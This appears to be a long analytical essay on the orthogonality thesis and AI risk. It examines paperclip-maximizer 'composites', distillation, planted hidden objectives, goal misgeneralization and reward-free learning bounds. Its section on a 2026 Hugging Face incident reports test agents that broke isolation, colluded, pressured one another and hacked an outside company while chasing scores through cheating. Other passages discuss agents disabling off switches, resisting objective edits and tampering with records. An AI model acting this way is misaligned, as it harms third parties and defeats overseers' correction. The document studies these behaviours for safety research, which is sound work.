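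The part of the composite that lists possible actions could more easily contain a mind. Engineers who wrote a short list for a paperclip machine would be unlikely to include disabling its off switch. A dangerous composite would therefore have to come up with such plans itself, and the part that proposes them might be the most intelligent part of the system. If that part had aims of its own, it could leave out plans that didn't suit them, and the objective would be applied only to the rest. The risk argument therefore assumes that the proposing part either has no aims or has aims that don't protect people.

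### From possible to probable

The fourth premise is about what people will build, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover. Some years ago a commenter on Armstrong's post about uncontrollable superintelligence made this objection, writing that versions of the thesis that are only about what is possible can't support the case for danger, because that case has several steps and each needs a probability that isn't negligible. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, the case is a "Pascal's Mugging", an argument for taking an enormous harm seriously however unlikely it is. Each uncertain step lowers the probability of the conclusion. Five independent steps with a probability of 0.9 each give a conclusion with a probability of about 0.59, while five at 0.5 give about 0.03.

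One of Yudkowsky's arguments for the thesis is about which minds are possible, but it is easily mistaken for one about which minds are likely. If a design for a mind takes a million bits to write down, there are 2^1,000,000 designs, and each is another chance for the claim "some mind has this property" to be true. He uses this effectively to loosen the intuition that an AI will naturally want certain things. But even if hardly any of these designs care about people, we can't conclude that the first superintelligence almost certainly won't, unless its builders pick a design at random. Nearly every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, but libraries are full of books that make sense because people wrote them on purpose.

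Developers mostly want machines that do what people want, which is a reason to expect more friendly composites than the size of the design space suggests. The practical routes to advanced AI might also limit its goals, as Wei Dai suggested, and companies might prefer many narrow systems to one general planner. But Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that values only digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This is plausible for the composite, since a rule that counts digits takes a line or two and nobody knows how to write a rule for welfare. Nobody has much reason to install the digit-counting rule, however, so the more likely danger is a short rule that resembles something people want, such as a company's income or a test score.

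The thesis still helps the argument by removing a reason to feel safe. Yudkowsky says it matters because it supports the claims that people could build a nice AI and that they could try and fail, in which case the AI would not decide to be nice anyway. The composite is good evidence for the second claim, since nothing in its loop would correct a badly written objective. Even someone who thinks superintelligences eventually discover morality should care about the time before they do. Another commenter on Armstrong's post observed that one would still want to make sure such a system didn't destroy the Earth first.

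How likely the failure is is a separate question, and the discussion under Armstrong's post shows how little evidence anyone had about it. One critic said that nobody could answer it without knowing the AI's architecture, and compared reasoning about it from first principles to the rain-making of ancient peoples. Armstrong asked what people should do if they had to decide before they knew. He said that the online AI courses he had started made him think AI would be less powerful than he had expected but its motives more alien, though he wasn't sure how much weight to give this impression. People can now examine real systems, which is better than guessing, though these systems are not built quite like the composite.

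### Reading, editing and removing the objective

If the risk argument needs only the composite, the same design might also offer some protection. The composite's objective is a piece of text, unlike a person's final goals, which no one can look up. Its makers can read or change it before they switch the machine on, or delete it and keep a predictor that only answers questions. By this reasoning, a composite should be safer than a mind with the same goal.

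The makers could read the first composite's complete objective, "most paperclips", without finding the plan to disable the switch. To find it, they would have to work out which actions score best, and they built the machine to do that for them.

Editing can work if the makers choose the right numbers. Suppose they subtract 20 points if the composite disables the switch. Disabling it then scores 70 and leaving it alone scores 60, so the composite disables it. If they subtract 40 points, disabling it scores 50 and the composite leaves it alone. But if the probability that they will switch the composite off rises from 0.5 to 0.9, leaving the switch alone scores only 28, so the 40-point penalty fails just when the makers most want to use the switch. They could choose a much larger penalty, but they would have to do the same for every other action they would regret, including those they hadn't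 thought of.

Editing the objective also requires access to it. The objective is outside the predictor, but it is still stored in a computer file, and the composite's actions may affect that file or the people who can change it. If the composite forecasts fewer paperclips after an edit, it has the same reason to prevent the edit as to disable the switch.

Karnofsky proposed a bigger change, removing the part that acts, which was debated publicly in 2012. In the example, his tool would print "disable the switch, then make paperclips", and its makers would presumably reject the plan, which is a real gain in safety. Yudkowsky replied, in part, that the Google Maps comparison makes the problem look too easy. A driver can see whether a route suits her, but a plan from a superhuman system might have far more consequences than anyone could review, and the summary might omit some important ones.

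The engineer Eric Drexler took the idea further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a bounded task, and that together these could do whatever people wanted from a superintelligence, including developing better AI. If he is right, nobody needs to build a single system that pursues one goal across the whole world, and the fourth premise of the risk argument is less likely to be true.

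Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) had already given two reasons to expect the opposite. The first is commercial. If a program takes 1,000 steps a day and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals take nearly 17 hours, and a competitor who lets the program act without approval will be faster and cheaper. The second is that choosing what to read, test and compute is also a form of action, so a system that can make these choices should become more intelligent than one that can't. These reasons suggest that people who have a safe tool will be tempted to connect it to something that acts, much as Tallinn feared, and that a developer who wants to keep the predictor separate, as Bengio and colleagues do, will have to resist a strong incentive. They don't show that tools are impossible or useless.

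### Agent programs and the Hugging Face incident

Companies now run language models inside agent programs. The program gives the model written instructions, carries out the commands the model writes, feeds the results back to it, and repeats. This is a composite in a loose sense, because an outer program turns a text predictor's output into actions. But the outer program doesn't score forecasts. The goal is written in the model's instructions, and the model chooses what to do next.

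In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent, meaning one run of a model, had to retrieve a piece of secret data by exploiting one particular flaw. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were runs of an unreleased research model. The agents took over some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

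Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

The assigned task alone doesn't explain the attack. If the instructions were the objective, the agents were not maximizing it. Under the instructions, each agent had to use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used another approach, so breaking into an unrelated company could not satisfy them. METR found that agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

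The agents seem mostly to have been pursuing a passing score. METR used an AI system to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Of the 100 agents, 97 cited access to, or information about, the program that would score their work, 66 cited credentials or infrastructure that the agents could share, and 21 cited helping other agents. METR didn't have time to check the sorting carefully, so the figures are rough. The reasons fit the instrumental convergence thesis fairly well, since credentials and computing resources are useful for almost any task. Yet nobody had written "get a passing score by any means" into the outer program. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* connects this behaviour with training, during which models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by probing parts of the system they weren't meant to touch. Such behaviour became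 more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The agents also misjudged what would improve their scores. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check how they got it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. A composite that aimed for a passing score and had a better predictor would have submitted the answer and stopped. More accurate prediction would have prevented the harm here, but the same composite might have attacked Hugging Face if the check had existed.

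Other behaviour is harder to explain by any score belonging to a single agent. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." If every available action scores zero, a wrapper has no reason to prefer one to another, but this agent preferred to help the group. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one cause of the incident. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A few agents behaved differently under the same kind of instructions, and METR found one that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

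The outer program does seem to matter. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on how often a model tried to break into systems outside its task, using either the simple instructions typical of research tests or the fuller program and instructions that its customers get. It found that the customer set-up could reduce the tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a reduction measured after the fact on one kind of task may not carry over to others. Still, the result suggests that one model can behave very differently in two wrappers, as someone who thinks in terms of composites would expect. But the instructions in OpenAI's tests influenced the model's choices, whereas the composite's objective fully determines the choice.

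The incident supports the view that danger doesn't depend on a unified mind. The agents were separate runs that often got in one another's way, and Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with them whether or not any of them had a goal in the philosopher's sense. Bostrom's soup is a fair description of them. But the incident counts against the idea that the goal to worry about is the one written outside the predictor. Anyone who read the instructions beforehand would have found a request to exploit one flaw in one program, with other methods ruled out. For systems like these, the risk argument needs a premise about what training has put into the model as well as one about the objective people attach to it.

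## Whether an outside goal can be brought inside a single system

Training can also move a goal from outside a model to inside it. If someone can turn the paperclip composite into a single system that makes paperclips without a wrapper, the objection that the goal is outside the mind applies only to the earlier version with the wrapper. A critic of the finished system could not point to one part that thinks and a separate part that has the goal.

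### The unlimited designer and the absorbed threat

Armstrong gives two arguments that such a system could exist. In the first, he imagines an AIXI-like super-agent with goal G and unlimited computing power, whose task is to design and train an AI that could run in our world and would accomplish G there. The super-agent itself couldn't exist, but Armstrong says this doesn't matter, because if it can succeed in the thought experiment, the AI it trains can exist as a real-world agent with goal G.

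Armstrong adds that anyone who denies the thesis for some goal G has to accept several surprising conclusions. A human society that badly wanted to build an efficient AI with goal G would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. No pattern of rewards or evolutionary pressure could produce such an AI. Because Armstrong counts a society as a kind of algorithm, the society couldn't achieve G by its own efforts either. He thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

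The super-agent adds less to the argument than it seems to. It can find a suitable design only if one exists, and whether one exists is the point in dispute. The society is better evidence, because people have organised themselves around some very odd projects, though often for money or glory. A system could also produce G without wanting it. A designer who cared only about paperclips would choose whichever design made the most of them, which might be a machine that makes them for pay.

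Armstrong's second argument starts from his program with a gunman inside it. In a gentler version, one routine acts like a corporation and pays the AI in an internal currency for progress towards G. Armstrong expects that anything like a human would come to adopt G as its own. If the AI did, its makers could delete the gunman or the corporation, and a single agent with goal G would remain.

That would answer the critic, but it depends on a fact about humans that may not hold for machines. It isn't reliable even for humans, since many people fill in forms for decades without coming to value the work. The predictor in an ordinary composite also can't be threatened, because it doesn't value survival or money, so its makers would have to train the goal into a network.

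### Distillation

Distillation means training one system to reproduce the outputs of another. For the composite it would go like this:

1. The makers put the composite in many situations and record the action it picks in each.
2. They show a new network the same situations, without the objective, and adjust it to make the recorded actions more probable.
3. They remove the predictor, the wrapper and the objective, and let the network choose.

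In symbols, the second step adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to make this total as small as possible:

`L(θ) = −Σₛ log π(a*(s) | s; θ)`

Here `s` is a situation, `a*(s)` is the action the composite chose in it, and `π` is the probability the network gives that action. A situation adds about 0.11 to the total if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

Suppose the chance of a successful build varies from town to town, while a success still makes 100 paperclips and waiting still yields 10. The paperclip composite builds whenever the chance is above 0.1. After training on enough examples, the network would do the same without calculating expected scores, and no part of it would have to resemble a line of code that counts paperclips.

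The best-known case is probably AlphaZero, DeepMind's program, which mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017. Its network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses the network to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the final results of the games, and the improved network guides the next round of search. Other researchers developed a similar method at about the same time and called it expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice.

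Training moved much of what AlphaZero's search had worked out into its network, which could then pick strong moves without looking ahead. The network also learned to estimate which positions lead to a win, although at the start only the rules for scoring a finished game contained any information about winning. But AlphaZero still searched when it played, and was considerably weaker without the search. The rules for scoring a game also stayed in separate code. Someone could make the composite play for a loss by changing one line, but would have to retrain the network to get the same result. In that respect the goal is more firmly part of the network than of the composite, though only within a board game.

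### Models trained to hold odd goals

Researchers now plant unusual aims in language models to test whether anyone can detect them. An early example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and to hide this aim. Four human teams then looked for the aim without knowing what it was, and three found it.

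Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 such models by combining 14 planted behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. In one behaviour, the model becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. In another, it subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and in a third, it steers conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached.

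One of the two planting methods is a form of distillation. The researchers gave a Claude model written instructions to act as a fictional assistant with the chosen behaviour, and collected 3,000 conversations in which it did so. They then trained another model, Llama 3.3 70B, on these and 3,000 ordinary conversations. The behaviour began as text outside the Claude model and ended up in Llama's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When the researchers tested Llama, they gave it the fictional assistant's name but no description of its behaviour. In the other method, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the assistant behaved in this way. This also produced the behaviour, without any demonstrations. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

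Nobody can read these aims the way the composite's makers can read its objective. An AI investigator that could chat with the models identified the planted behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts, and the most helpful added tool raised this to 58 per cent. For models trained on demonstrations and then given the tougher training against confessing, the investigator's average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent.

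This is fairly good evidence that an aim can move from instructions into a network, but weaker evidence about final goals. A model that flatters everyone may have a habit without any further purpose, and the researchers had trained these models to play a named character. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also applied a stricter test to 13 of the models, in versions built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour more than half the time when prompted to, and the researchers had to be confident that its rate was at least 20 percentage points above that of the unmodified Qwen. Seven models passed.

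Planting a behaviour can also damage a model's other abilities. If the behaviours themselves caused this damage, it would count against the strong form of the thesis, which says that an agent need be no less efficient than its goal requires. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. On a test of conversation, these models averaged 85.7 per cent of the original model's score. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with a different method, training on pairs of better and worse answers, the scores recovered significantly. They also compared two models that showed another planted behaviour equally often, 71 per cent of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself.

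So much of the damage seems to come from how people train the models, and the strong form survives this evidence. Wang and colleagues reduce the damage further by mixing the trained weights, W₁, with the original ones, W₀:

`W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W₁`

The model keeps the full planted behaviour when `q` is 1 and is the original model again when `q` is 0. Values in between restore more of the original abilities but weaken the behaviour, so some tradeoff remains.

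### Learning a stand-in for the goal

Distillation at best makes the network agree with the composite in the situations its makers recorded. Suppose the machine available to the composite made paperclips in every recorded town, but makes staples in a new one. The composite predicts that running the machine there will produce no paperclips, so it waits. The network may still run the machine, because the records fit the goal "run the machine" just as well as "make paperclips".

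Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines it as an agent being capable both in training and in new situations, but failing to pursue its training objective in the new ones. Training may produce an agent that pursues a very different objective if the training situations don't distinguish the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts goal misgeneralization with goal misspecification, where the objective people give the system is itself imperfect.

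The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the result and found that the agent learned to collect coins anywhere if the coin's position varied within just the last fifth of each training level.

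An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway, so these failures are easy to miss. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent in the paper kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards, and it would turn back for the coin.

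Later work measured how many training cases must distinguish the intended goal from one that usually gives the same result. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked nearly as well as looking for cheese. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough to put the cheese elsewhere in about 1 per cent of cases.

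They also prove that training may not teach the mouse to look for cheese if the cheese is rarely away from the corner. Suppose each maze is worth at most 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in 0.5 per cent of them. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 points on average. If training stops once the mouse is within 0.01 points of the best possible average, the mouse may never learn to look for cheese.

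The proposed remedy adds a second program that chooses the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that always goes to the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those mazes. In an idealised form, this method provably prevents goal misgeneralization. The working versions usually did better than standard training, but they could still fail when mazes with the cheese away from the corner were very rare or when the program's estimate of the best possible score was wrong. The method also needs someone to give the right reward in the unusual cases.

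The makers of a composite have an advantage here because they can ask it what it would do in any situation they can describe, including a town where the machine makes staples, and add the answer to the network's training data. They still have to come up with the situations themselves or use a program to generate them.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal agents pursue when their training leaves it ambiguous. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Finally, Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

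The agents' preferences were roughly consistent, even though they hadn't been trained how to choose. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back for testing. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and preferences from the first round of training often lasted through the second, even for features that the second round didn't reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. Swapping the order of the two rounds could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

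These are small networks in simple mazes, but they show that a single network can have stable preferences without a wrapper. They also suggest that the preferences depend on which features the network detects most easily and what it learned first, so it may end up with a different goal from the one its makers wanted. Something similar may happen in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving around a grid always fetched a key when it needed one to unlock a door, but useless objects that looked like goals also influenced its behaviour. The paper's tentative explanation is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

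A network that learns a stand-in for the intended goal still has a goal, usually a pointless one. An agent that runs expertly to the end of a level for no reason is a small example of what is possible under the orthogonality thesis. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, improving its model of the world can make things worse, because it will pursue the wrong goal more competently. However, these failures weaken the inference that because a composite system can have goal G, a single network can have the same goal.

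The experimental results also fit a doubt Armstrong raises about the view that superintelligences will converge on a few goals. If designers can't give a system the goal they intend, he asks, why would their failed attempts produce the same goals instead of many different ones? In the experiments, the unintended goals involved corners, dishes and the ends of levels, depending on the training.

### Whether the goal would last

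Even if a network acquired G, it might lose it later by rewriting itself or building a successor. The usual reply is that it would avoid changes that removed G, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Armstrong extends this argument to designers. A designer with an immoral goal who suspected that intelligent machines drift towards morality would program its AI not to care about morality and use every other available trick to prevent the drift.

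Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) collect many exceptions in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that an agent will usually change its goal only if it cares how others treat it, others can at least partly observe its goal, and it expects the change to serve its old goal better.

In one example, a paperclip-maker can make 40 paperclips alone or 100 with Alice's help, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its total by 20. Once she has helped, it would have 80 paperclips if it kept the promise and 100 if it broke it, so it would break it. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. But if the paperclip-maker visibly changes its objective to subtract 50 points for a broken promise, breaking the promise scores 50 and keeping it scores 80. Alice can then trust it, so she helps, and it ends up with 80 paperclips instead of 40.

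An agent might change its own goals so that it hates giving in to blackmail and nobody bothers to threaten it. In the oddest example, an agent that wants to make paperclips expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and so produce the paperclips it originally wanted.

A series of such changes could turn an agent against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker that form an alliance, each agreeing to value both products equally. They then meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new shared standard, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip-maker now hates paperclips, although it chose each change. It could have prevented this by making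 its first change in a way that ruled out any later change unacceptable under its original goal.

Miller and colleagues' most extreme case is a world of equally advanced AIs that are all struggling to survive and can't agree to limit their competition. Each could gain a little by giving more weight to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy, and any that didn't would die. The survivors would give nearly all their weight to these traits and might end up with almost the same goal, whatever goals they started with.

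They argue that these cases violate the orthogonality thesis, but only if it means that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept that an agent far more powerful than everything around it would have no such reason to change. The cases don't affect the weak form of the thesis. These cases also don't favour kindness, because an AI that loved humanity would face the same pressure to become vengeful as one that loved paperclips.

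A different argument holds that self-reference limits which goals are possible. An AI that acts on the physical world has to include itself in its model of that world. It might then find it easier to corrupt the model than to change the world, unless its goal includes keeping the model accurate. If so, Armstrong's exception for goals about an agent's own intelligence is too narrow, because every goal about the physical world would have to include keeping the model accurate.

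The composite suggests that the clause isn't needed. We can add a fourth action, tampering, which makes the composite's records show a million paperclips but produces none. If the objective scores the paperclips that the predictor forecasts, tampering scores 0 and the composite builds. Even without the clause, it has a reason to protect its model, because an accurate model is useful for making paperclips. If the objective scores the number in the records, tampering easily scores highest. Miller and colleagues say of similar cases that the agent's goal was never what its makers thought it was.

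It may be much harder to give a trained network the first of these objectives, because its trainers often have only the records to work from. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has a related doubt. Christiano sees a significant probability that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself and has limited computing power, though he doesn't think this is the most likely outcome. One possible reason is that when such an AI retrains parts of itself, it can properly supervise only goals that depend directly on its sensory input.

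A composite could copy its objective into a successor word for word, but a network with no written objective might have to train its successor on examples. The successor could learn a stand-in for the intended goal, as the network itself may have done. This gives the moral realist little support, since Yudkowsky notes that the unstable goals might include the human-friendly ones.

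## What it costs one predictor to serve every objective

Some critics of the construction say that a predictor able to serve every objective would be wasteful, since an agent with one goal can ignore most of the world. Researchers can measure this waste using reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The results largely support the critics on this point, though they come from small artificial worlds.

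The standard description of such a world is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of reaching each next state after each action in each state. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the composite, the predictor has to model the transition probabilities, and the reward function is the objective.

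### Exploring before anyone sets the objective

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much experience a learner needs if nobody tells it the reward until it has finished exploring. The learner goes through a series of episodes, each with the same number of steps, and sees states but no rewards. Then exploration stops, and someone gives it a reward function, perhaps one chosen to be difficult. It has to find a good policy from its records alone. Their method works as follows:

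1. For each state and each step of an episode, the learner finds policies that make it as likely as possible to be in that state at that step.
2. It runs a random mixture of these policies and records what happens.
3. It estimates each transition probability by counting.
4. When it receives a reward function, a planning program finds a good policy for the estimated probabilities.

This is close to building the composite, because the third step produces a predictor and the fourth attaches an objective to it. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the same records are good enough for every reward function at once. So in these worlds one predictor can serve every objective, which is the stronger of the two claims about predictors and goals. The records needn't cover states that the learner could hardly ever reach under any policy, because those states contribute almost nothing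 to the expected total reward.

The cost depends on the number of states `S`, the number of actions `A`, the number of steps in an episode `H`, and the permitted shortfall `ε`. The shortfall is how far the policy's expected total reward may fall below the best possible, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner needs this many episodes:

| Task | Episodes |
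|---|---|
| One reward function, known from the start | `SAH²/ε²` |
| Every reward function, lower limit for any method | `S²AH²/ε²` |
| Every reward function, enough for Jin and colleagues' method | `S²AH⁵/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε` |

The extra factor of `S` arises because a learner that knows its reward mainly has to estimate one number for each action in each state, which is how good the next state will be on average. If the reward could be anything, the learner has to estimate the probability of each possible next state.

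The proof of the lower limit uses a world where one action can lead to any of many final states, all with nearly the same probability. A reward function can favour any subset of those states. To do well on all such functions, the learner has to detect small differences across all the probabilities. Jin and colleagues then put many copies of this problem into one larger world, so the learner has to solve every copy.

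### A thousand states

In a world with 1,000 states, 10 actions and episodes of 10 steps, with an allowed shortfall of 0.1 out of a possible total of 10, the formula gives 100 million episodes for one known reward. The lower limit for every reward is 100 billion. At one episode a second, that is about 3 years against about 3,200. The omitted constants could change both figures, but the formulas differ by a factor of exactly `S`, because the horizon factor is `H²` in each. Serving every objective therefore takes about a thousand times as many episodes in this world, and the ratio would be the same for any number of actions or steps.

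That is a lower bound on the data needed, and the upper bound that Jin and colleagues prove for their own method is much higher. Its first term has `H⁵` instead of `H²`, which makes it another thousand times larger when episodes have 10 steps. They treat the second term as less important because it grows more slowly as the permitted shortfall shrinks. In this example, however, the second term is about ten million times larger than the first, and it would remain larger unless the shortfall were below about 10⁻⁸. The amount of data actually needed lies somewhere between the two bounds.

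Preparing for every objective takes about 100 billion episodes, a thousand times as many as someone who wants only paperclips would need. But learning 1,000 objectives separately, starting afresh each time, would also take about 100 billion. Jin and colleagues had users with many objectives in mind, because people who design rewards often adjust them repeatedly until the program behaves as they want. Their lower limit on the number of episodes also assumes an unlimited supply of reward functions. They left open whether fewer episodes would be enough to prepare for a few functions that were fixed in advance but hidden during exploration.

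Structure in the world can reduce the number of episodes needed. The formulas above treat every state as unrelated to every other, so nothing learned about one factory applies to the next. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) instead assumes that a short list of `d` features describes each action in each state, and that the transition probabilities depend linearly on these features. According to *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), one method for such problems needs on the order of `d³H⁶/ε²` episodes, apart from a logarithmic factor, and this formula does not include the number of states.

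With 10 features and the same 10 steps and shortfall, this again comes to 100 billion episodes, which is no better than the lower limit without features for 1,000 states. But with a million states, that limit would rise to 10¹⁷ episodes, while the figure with features would stay the same. If the assumption holds, it would then reduce the number of episodes by a factor of at least a million.

Any realistic world would need some such assumption. A description with 100 yes-or-no facts allows about 10³⁰ states, so even an agent with one known reward could never visit them all. Every capable agent therefore has to rely on structure, whatever its goal. How much more a predictor must learn to serve every objective would then depend on how much of that structure different objectives share, which these formulas don't measure.

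### Spending a small model on one objective

A predictor also has limited room to store what it learns. Suppose it can store only one probability and has to use it as the chance of success for both building paperclips and planting trees. The true chances are 0.05 for paperclips and 0.9 for trees. As before, a successful build produces 100 paperclips, a successful planting produces 50 trees, and waiting produces 10 of each. The table shows what each composite does and the true expected result of doing it.

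| Stored probability | Paperclip objective | Tree objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Waits: 10 paperclips | Waits: 10 trees |
| 0.475 | Builds: 5 paperclips | Plants: 45 trees |
| 0.9 | Builds: 5 paperclips | Plants: 45 trees |

The middle value is the average of the two true chances, and a predictor trained to fit equal amounts of data about building and planting would learn it. With that value, the composite chooses correctly for trees but not for paperclips. No single number works for both, because the composite should wait rather than build, which requires a stored value of at most 0.1, and plant rather than wait, which requires a value above 0.2. If the same predictor could store a second number, it could serve both objectives.

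Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general principle. Planning programs often start with a rough estimate of how good each state is, called a value function, and improve it by looking one step ahead:

`new v(s) = expected value of [ r(s, a) + γ·v(s′) ]`

Here `s′` is the next state and `γ` is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same improved estimates for every policy and function in the set. A planner that uses only those policies and functions would get the same results from either model, even if one model was wrong about almost everything else.

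A model can be wrong in many ways if it only has to be right about a few value functions. In a world with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the transition probabilities include nearly ten million independent numbers. If the model has to be right about only ten value functions, though under every policy, up to 9.9 million of those numbers can still vary, by Grimm and colleagues' formula. Adding more functions leaves fewer acceptable models, and once the functions cover every possibility, only the true model is acceptable.

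Grimm and colleagues also compared models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible with models trained to give accurate results for selected value functions. The tasks were simple, such as moving between rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The second kind of model generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues suggest that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that conventional training may direct effort to irrelevant parts of the environment.

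These results support the critics who say an efficient predictor would not be goal-neutral. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, even when the agent has many tasks. But specialisation also lets a paperclip-maker pursue its goal with less memory than a universal predictor would use.

### One representation for many rewards

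*Orthogonality is expensive* describes a choice between planning from scratch for each objective and storing a policy that works for only one. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) describes a third option, in which a system does most of its computation before it knows the reward and can then produce a policy for any reward almost immediately.

Their method uses the fact that a policy's expected total reward depends on how much time it spends in each place and how much reward that place gives. Only the second of these depends on the objective. In symbols,

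`Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′, a′) · r(s′, a′)`

where `Q(s, a)` is the expected total after taking action `a` in state `s` and following the policy from then on. `M` is the expected time the policy will later spend taking action `a′` in state `s′`, with later time counting for less. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, `M` has 100 million entries for each policy. Touati and Ollivier therefore approximate it by multiplying two short lists of `d` numbers:

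`M(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)`

The forward list, `F`, describes where the agent can get from here, and the backward list, `B`, describes how it can reach a given place. To handle a new objective, the system multiplies each reward by the matching backward list and averages the results to get `z`, a code for the objective. In each state it then takes the action for which `F(s, a, z) · z` is largest, without needing to plan ahead.

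If the training is perfect, this gives the best policy for any reward. In a finite world, perfect training is possible when `d` is larger than the number of states times the number of actions, which means over 10,000 numbers in each list for the example above. Shorter lists cause errors, but Touati and Ollivier prove a limit on the damage. If `e` is the average error in the approximation, the policy's expected total falls short of the best by at most

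`3e · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)`

If `e` is 0.001, `γ` is 0.99 and the largest reward is 1, the shortfall is at most 0.3 out of a highest possible total of 100.

The length of the lists determines which objectives the system can tell apart. Suppose there are four equally common places, an east and a west factory and an east and a west field, `d` is 1, and training has set `B` to 1 for both factories and −1 for both fields. An objective that gives one point for being at a factory has the code (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. One that gives a point for being in the east has the code (1 + 0 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0, so every action scores 0 and the system does not favor going east. A second number in each list could record east and west, which would let the system pursue both objectives.

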